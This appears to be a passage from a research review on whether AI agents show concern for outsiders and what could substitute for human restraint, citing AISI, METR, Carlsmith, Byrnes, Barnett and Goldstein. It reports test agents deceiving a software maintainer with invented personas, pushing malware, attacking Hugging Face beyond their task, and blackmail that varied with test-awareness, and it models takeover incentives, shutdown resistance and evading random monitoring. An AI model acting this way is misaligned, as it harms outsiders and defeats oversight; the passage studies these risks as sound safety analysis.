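| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are only a rough comparison, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, and it sent deceptive messages to other people. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used one of its invented people to support the denial. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

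AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought trained models would need to be told. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the report, found the attacks entirely unsurprising under those conditions. But removing a barrier explains only why an agent could deceive people, not why it did. A human tester with the same access would normally know not to trick a stranger into accepting malware.

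### Absence of concern or concern overridden

The incidents are consistent with two explanations. The agents may have given no weight to outsiders and left them alone only when harming them was no use. Or they may have had some concern for outsiders but given the task more weight, like a manager who dislikes lying to customers but does it to meet a sales target.

The difference can be expressed as the weight, *w*, that an agent gives to harm. Suppose the agent harms an outsider whenever the benefit to its task, *b*, is greater than *wh*, where *h* is the harm done. If *w* is zero, the agent will do any amount of harm for any benefit. If *w* is small but positive, it will do minor harm for a small benefit but will stop when the harm becomes large enough. An observer who sees only one harmful act cannot tell which kind of agent did it.

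Experiments that vary the harm and the benefit separately could tell them apart:

| Change to the test | Agent with no concern | Agent whose concern the task overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Offer two equally good methods, only one of which harms somebody | Uses either method | Uses the harmless method |
| Make the harmless method slightly slower | Uses the harmful method | Often still uses the harmless method |
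| Increase the harm but keep the benefit the same | Behaves as before | Does harm less often |
| Make the task easy to complete honestly | Still does harm if it saves effort | Usually stops |

An agent that simply obeyed a rule against hacking would also choose the harmless method. To distinguish concern for people from obedience, researchers would need to compare actions that the rules forbid equally but that hurt people to different degrees. The agent would also need to believe that the people were real and that nobody would catch it.

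The evidence is mixed. The agent that attacked Hugging Face but would not delete its machines behaved as if greater harm mattered, which suggests some concern. But many of the doubts that METR quotes are about what the user had authorised, not what would happen to the victims. In AISI's tests, some agents took unsanctioned action even when they had the instructions needed to complete the exercise properly, so an impossible task cannot explain all of their behaviour.

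An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drives its choices, so measuring its internal activity might help. Researchers could check whether patterns that represent a victim's suffering are active before a harmful act, and whether strengthening them makes the act less likely. If the patterns were active and strengthening them had this effect, developers might be able to increase an existing concern. If they were active but strengthening them had no effect, the model would represent the suffering without using that information to decide what to do.

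Any concern the agents had was weak, since the prospect of success in a test exercise outweighed it for most of the agents that encountered the attack on Hugging Face. People under the power of a similar system could not rely on such concern to protect them if the system had a use for their land or energy.

### Power, rarity and suspicion of a test

None of these systems held lasting power over people. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of the alert, Hugging Face cut off its attackers, and the maintainer could say no. The experiments therefore show how AI systems behave when people can still stop them, but not whether a system would become more ruthless once resistance was hopeless or would leave people alone because they no longer stood in its way.

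The incidents are also poor evidence of how often models harm outsiders. They happened in hacking exercises with important safeguards switched off. Most of AISI's runs went as intended, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside such tests.

Finally, models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it wrote that it thought it was being tested. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who saw only the runs where the model suspected a test would have thought it much safer than it was.

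A model might also behave worse if it suspects it is being tested. AISI does not know when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how strongly it believed that the people it deceived were part of the exercise. If it thought they were fictional characters, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, though the maintainer would have been in the same danger either way.

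## Whether AI restraint could rest on something other than human-like motives

An AI could lack empathy, family ties and any human respect for norms, and still leave people alone. Developers might train it to refuse certain actions whatever its other goals, or governments might ensure that it gains more from peace than from theft. If such substitutes work, the fourth premise, that advanced AI may lack the features behind human restraint, could be true without being very alarming. The substitutes would probably be least reliable if the AI were so strong that nobody could correct or punish it.

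### Following instructions with alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange desires, and that a superintelligence with such desires would take over and create a world that people would find worthless. Carlsmith accepts much of this, including that if an AI pursued its own long-term goals with enough power, even slightly wrong goals could ruin the future. Anyone who built what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one trusted to run the future without correction, would have to get its values exactly right.

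But Carlsmith does not think anyone should try to build a sovereign. Even one with perfect values would probably seize power, because it could do more good that way. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking over. Yudkowsky calls AIs of roughly this kind "corrigible".

The motives that matter most here concern actions rather than outcomes. An honest person refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will somehow lead her or others to tell five later. Suppose an owner instructs an AI to make money for ten years, then tells it to shut down in the third year. An AI that wanted to follow its instructions would shut down, even though it could then follow no others, whereas one that wanted the money would have a reason to resist.

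Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives for restraint can be somewhat alien and still be safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI is dangerous only if the two differ in a situation where it could do great harm, and the difference leads it to do that harm. He compares this with recognising cats. A program with a rather odd concept of a cat can still sort cat photographs reliably, but small errors in that concept would matter much more if it had to produce the most catlike image possible.

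He also lists four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue: how much it wants power, how content it is without power, how averse it is to the means of getting it, and how much it fears failure. A simple formula shows how these might combine. Let staying within bounds be worth S to the AI, a successful takeover V and a failed one F, and let k be the weight of its reluctance to attempt one at all. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, the AI makes it only if

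pV + (1 − p)F − k > S.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, not attempting one at 60, and a failed attempt at 0. With no reluctance, it attempts a takeover once its chance of success exceeds 60%. If reluctance subtracts 20 from the value of trying, the threshold rises to 80%. If it subtracts 45, the AI never tries, even when success is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of an AI's many desires to be insatiable, but Carlsmith replies that wanting more power is not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover if other motives outweigh that desire.

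As p approaches 1, F has less and less effect, so fear of failure cannot restrain an AI that is sure to win. Contentment and reluctance still can, but they might not be enough, because a more capable AI could also do more with power. If V rose to 120, the AI with a reluctance of 45 would attack once its chance of success exceeded 87.5%.

Making k infinite would solve this problem but cause others. An AI with an absolute ban on lying might devote itself to reducing the chance that anything it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite constraints, though he admits they might be too weak. An AI might also find a harmful route that its constraints don't cover, or build another AI that lacks them.

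A stronger AI would have more ways to take power. Suppose it has fifty, and training gives a 99% chance that it will refuse each one. If these chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that it will accept at least one. A general aversion to taking power would work better than fifty separate prohibitions, and Carlsmith hopes developers might eventually be able to instruct an AI simply to behave corrigibly.

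Obedience also doesn't restrain the person giving the orders. Human rulers have needed other people to fight for them, and those people could refuse, as some of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 did. A ruler with perfectly obedient AIs would not face even that modest check, so the AI's instructions or other constraints would have to protect people from its owner as well as from the AI.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

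Carlsmith's plan has four steps. First, developers get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue. Second, they make sure it isn't behaving well merely to mislead them. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until they can justifiably predict what it will do in dangerous ones. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out rogue actions.

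The doubts concern the second and third steps. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that an AI that cared only about reward would behave well only until it could escape its developers' control. Until then, developers could not tell it from an obedient AI. Another reader suspected that training would only add an outer layer of constraint to an AI that still worked mainly to complete its task. Such an AI might treat a person's order to stop as another obstacle.

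Carlsmith is also very worried about AIs that fake good behaviour, and he notes that image classifiers have no comparable reason to deceive anyone. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to assume that moving from safe to dangerous situations must be a huge leap. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no means of going rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI could not tell which tasks they would check, the unchecked tasks would look just like those it had trained on.

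Random checks could keep an AI honest for a long time, but they would work partly by making it unsure whether anyone is watching. An AI strong enough to ignore the inspectors would no longer need to worry about being watched. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a further reason for caution, since many recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. Important safeguards had been switched off for those agents, but an AI that people could no longer control would also be free of safeguards.

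Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help researchers make later AIs safe. He calls relying on superintelligences with alien motives "extremely scary" and wants the earlier AIs to help find an alternative.

### Designing social drives

Byrnes would write some human social motives into the reward function of the brain-like reinforcement learners that he expects to become AGI. He would leave out others, such as spite, and he doesn't want an AI with a teenager's angst or a craving for status.

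The two human drives Byrnes most wants to adapt for AI are Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure feel good and their distress feel bad. On its own it could be disastrous, because a powerful AI might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this by making them proud of respecting others' wishes. Byrnes thinks an AI would need a balance between the two drives, but he doesn't know how to set it.

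To build them, programmers would first need to identify the AI's internal representations of human emotions. They would then have to make the AI apply those representations when it thinks about people, perhaps with detectors for human faces and voices, and connect the results to reward. Byrnes has ideas for each step but no finished design, and he names several ways the approach could fail.

One risk is that an AI might care about the wrong things. If the mechanism that triggers its concern failed to recognize people, it might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. If the mechanism responded too easily, the AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people's reactions depend directly on how honest it seems. Or it might respect social norms while gradually changing them to suit its other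 goals.

Byrnes also worries that pride in good conduct may depend on some chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible. Yet people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, who will not catch them in any ordinary sense. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

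Byrnes suggests two ways people come to take pride in something. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm. Byrnes finds the second more promising for AI. An AI that innately disliked confusion might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it, whereas one that started out wanting approval might learn to flatter people.

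His preferred plan is to build an AI of this truth-loving kind and have it advise people on the dangers of superintelligence, without acting on its own. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. If the plan worked, the AI's restraint would not depend on people's ability to punish it, but a mistake could be permanent once the AI had become too strong to correct.

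### Rights and property for AIs

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett proposes a way to make restraint worthwhile for an AI without changing what it wants. He expects the first AIs with independent goals to be too weak to take over. Their owners could modify them or shut them down at any time, so an AI whose goals differed from its owner's would have good reason to hide those goals or escape. Barnett would let such AIs own themselves and their property, make contracts and bring legal claims, so that they could pursue their goals openly through trade. He thinks this precaution would sacrifice little, because AIs that already shared people's goals could give their income back.

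In the formula above, rights raise S. If an AI with no reluctance gets nothing by obeying, and a failed escape would leave it no worse off, any chance of success makes an escape worth trying. If rights let it obtain 40% of what it would gain from a successful escape, it tries only when its chance of success exceeds 40%. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's proposal gave the human parallel of drug cartels, which may turn to violence because they cannot ask the state to protect their property.

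Byrnes compares giving AIs rights to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. He argues that an AI that wants something the law forbids will look for ways to get it. It might want to own property now and to pollute or stockpile weapons later. This is a good reason to doubt that rights would end deception, but they could still reduce it, because an AI with more to lose has less reason to take risks.

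As in Fearon's bargaining model, the protection weakens as the AI becomes more certain of winning. The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have explored training AIs to be risk-averse as a possible way around this. If a modest payment gave an AI 95% of the satisfaction it could ever have, it would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 95%. In reply to a defender of this idea, Byrnes said that once an AI can act in the world without human checks, it may be able to take what it wants at no risk.

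Property rights could also help create that imbalance. If AIs owned 1% of all wealth, and their holdings grew by 20% a year while people's grew by 5%, AIs would own more than half after about 35 years. Barnett might welcome the growth, since people would be more than five times as rich by then. But people's safety would increasingly depend on AIs choosing to obey the law, much as the Cherokee depended on the United States, which removed them even after a Supreme Court ruling in their favor.

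Barnett does not propose abandoning other controls, and his case for rights is strongest while people can still enforce the law against AIs.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein expects war to come from disagreements about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on fighting. He offers remedies for each. To reduce disagreement, he proposes better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AIs reach their decisions, and war games involving AI. Developers could also design AIs to analyse evidence as people do. These measures might prevent a war caused by people underestimating an AI. But if the AI were far stronger, better information would only make its advantage clear to both sides.

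To prevent sudden shifts in power, Goldstein would limit how fast AI abilities grow and stop AIs from improving other AIs. These limits would preserve people's ability to retaliate, but they would not restrain an AI that was no longer deterred by retaliation. They therefore have to work before anyone builds such an AI, and they could fail if a single developer ignored them.

To address the lack of shared limits, he suggests giving AIs things to lose that resemble what people could lose. These might include physical or partly biological bodies, a clear division between civilian and military systems, or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that each side publish a list of what it would destroy in response to particular attacks. For example, people might announce that they would destroy a particular computing centre if AIs destroyed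 a particular city. The threat would deter AIs only while people could carry it out.

Another group of remedies would make it harder for AIs to unite against people. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. AIs with very different designs might similarly struggle to coordinate. AIs with legal rights in existing countries might also come to identify with those countries rather than with each other, and some might then defend people even when people could no longer defend themselves.

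Goldstein also draws on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. He suggests making AIs citizens of existing democracies or helping them form a democratic state. A separate state would provide clear borders, but also a government through which AIs could act together. If AIs instead became citizens of existing democracies and every copy of a model had a vote, they could win elections by running more copies, and people would have no prospect of returning to power.

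A democratic government also does not guarantee restraint towards a much weaker people. The Cherokee had a written constitution and elected leaders when the elected government of the United States removed them from their land. Scholars of the democratic peace might answer that they study wars between recognised states, but people facing a vastly stronger AI state could be in a position more like the Cherokee's.

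### What the substitutes replace

The proposals replace different human restraints, and only those that change an AI's motives could work without some remaining check on its power.

| Substitute | Human restraint it could replace | What it leaves unreplaced | If AI is far stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse rogue actions | Intrinsic norm-following | Empathy, kinship | Could work if the training carries over |
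| Engineered social drives | Empathy and pride in following norms | Kinship, fear of reversal | Could work, but nobody has a finished design |
| Legal rights and property | Gains from trade, fear of punishment | Empathy, intrinsic norm-following | Fails if AI gains more by breaking the law |
| Measuring and capping abilities | Fear of retaliation | Empathy, kinship, norms | Must work before AI becomes that strong |
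| Bodies, territory and citizenship | Shared limits on war, some group loyalty | Empathy | Mostly fails, unless some AIs side with people |

Substitutes for human-like motives that would fail against a far stronger AI could still help people develop ones that might work. Caps on ability would give researchers more time to test an AI's motives while they could still correct it. Giving the AI rights might make it more willing to reveal goals it would otherwise hide. But if developers used that time only to make AIs more capable, they would lose these outside checks before they knew whether anything inside the AI could replace them.
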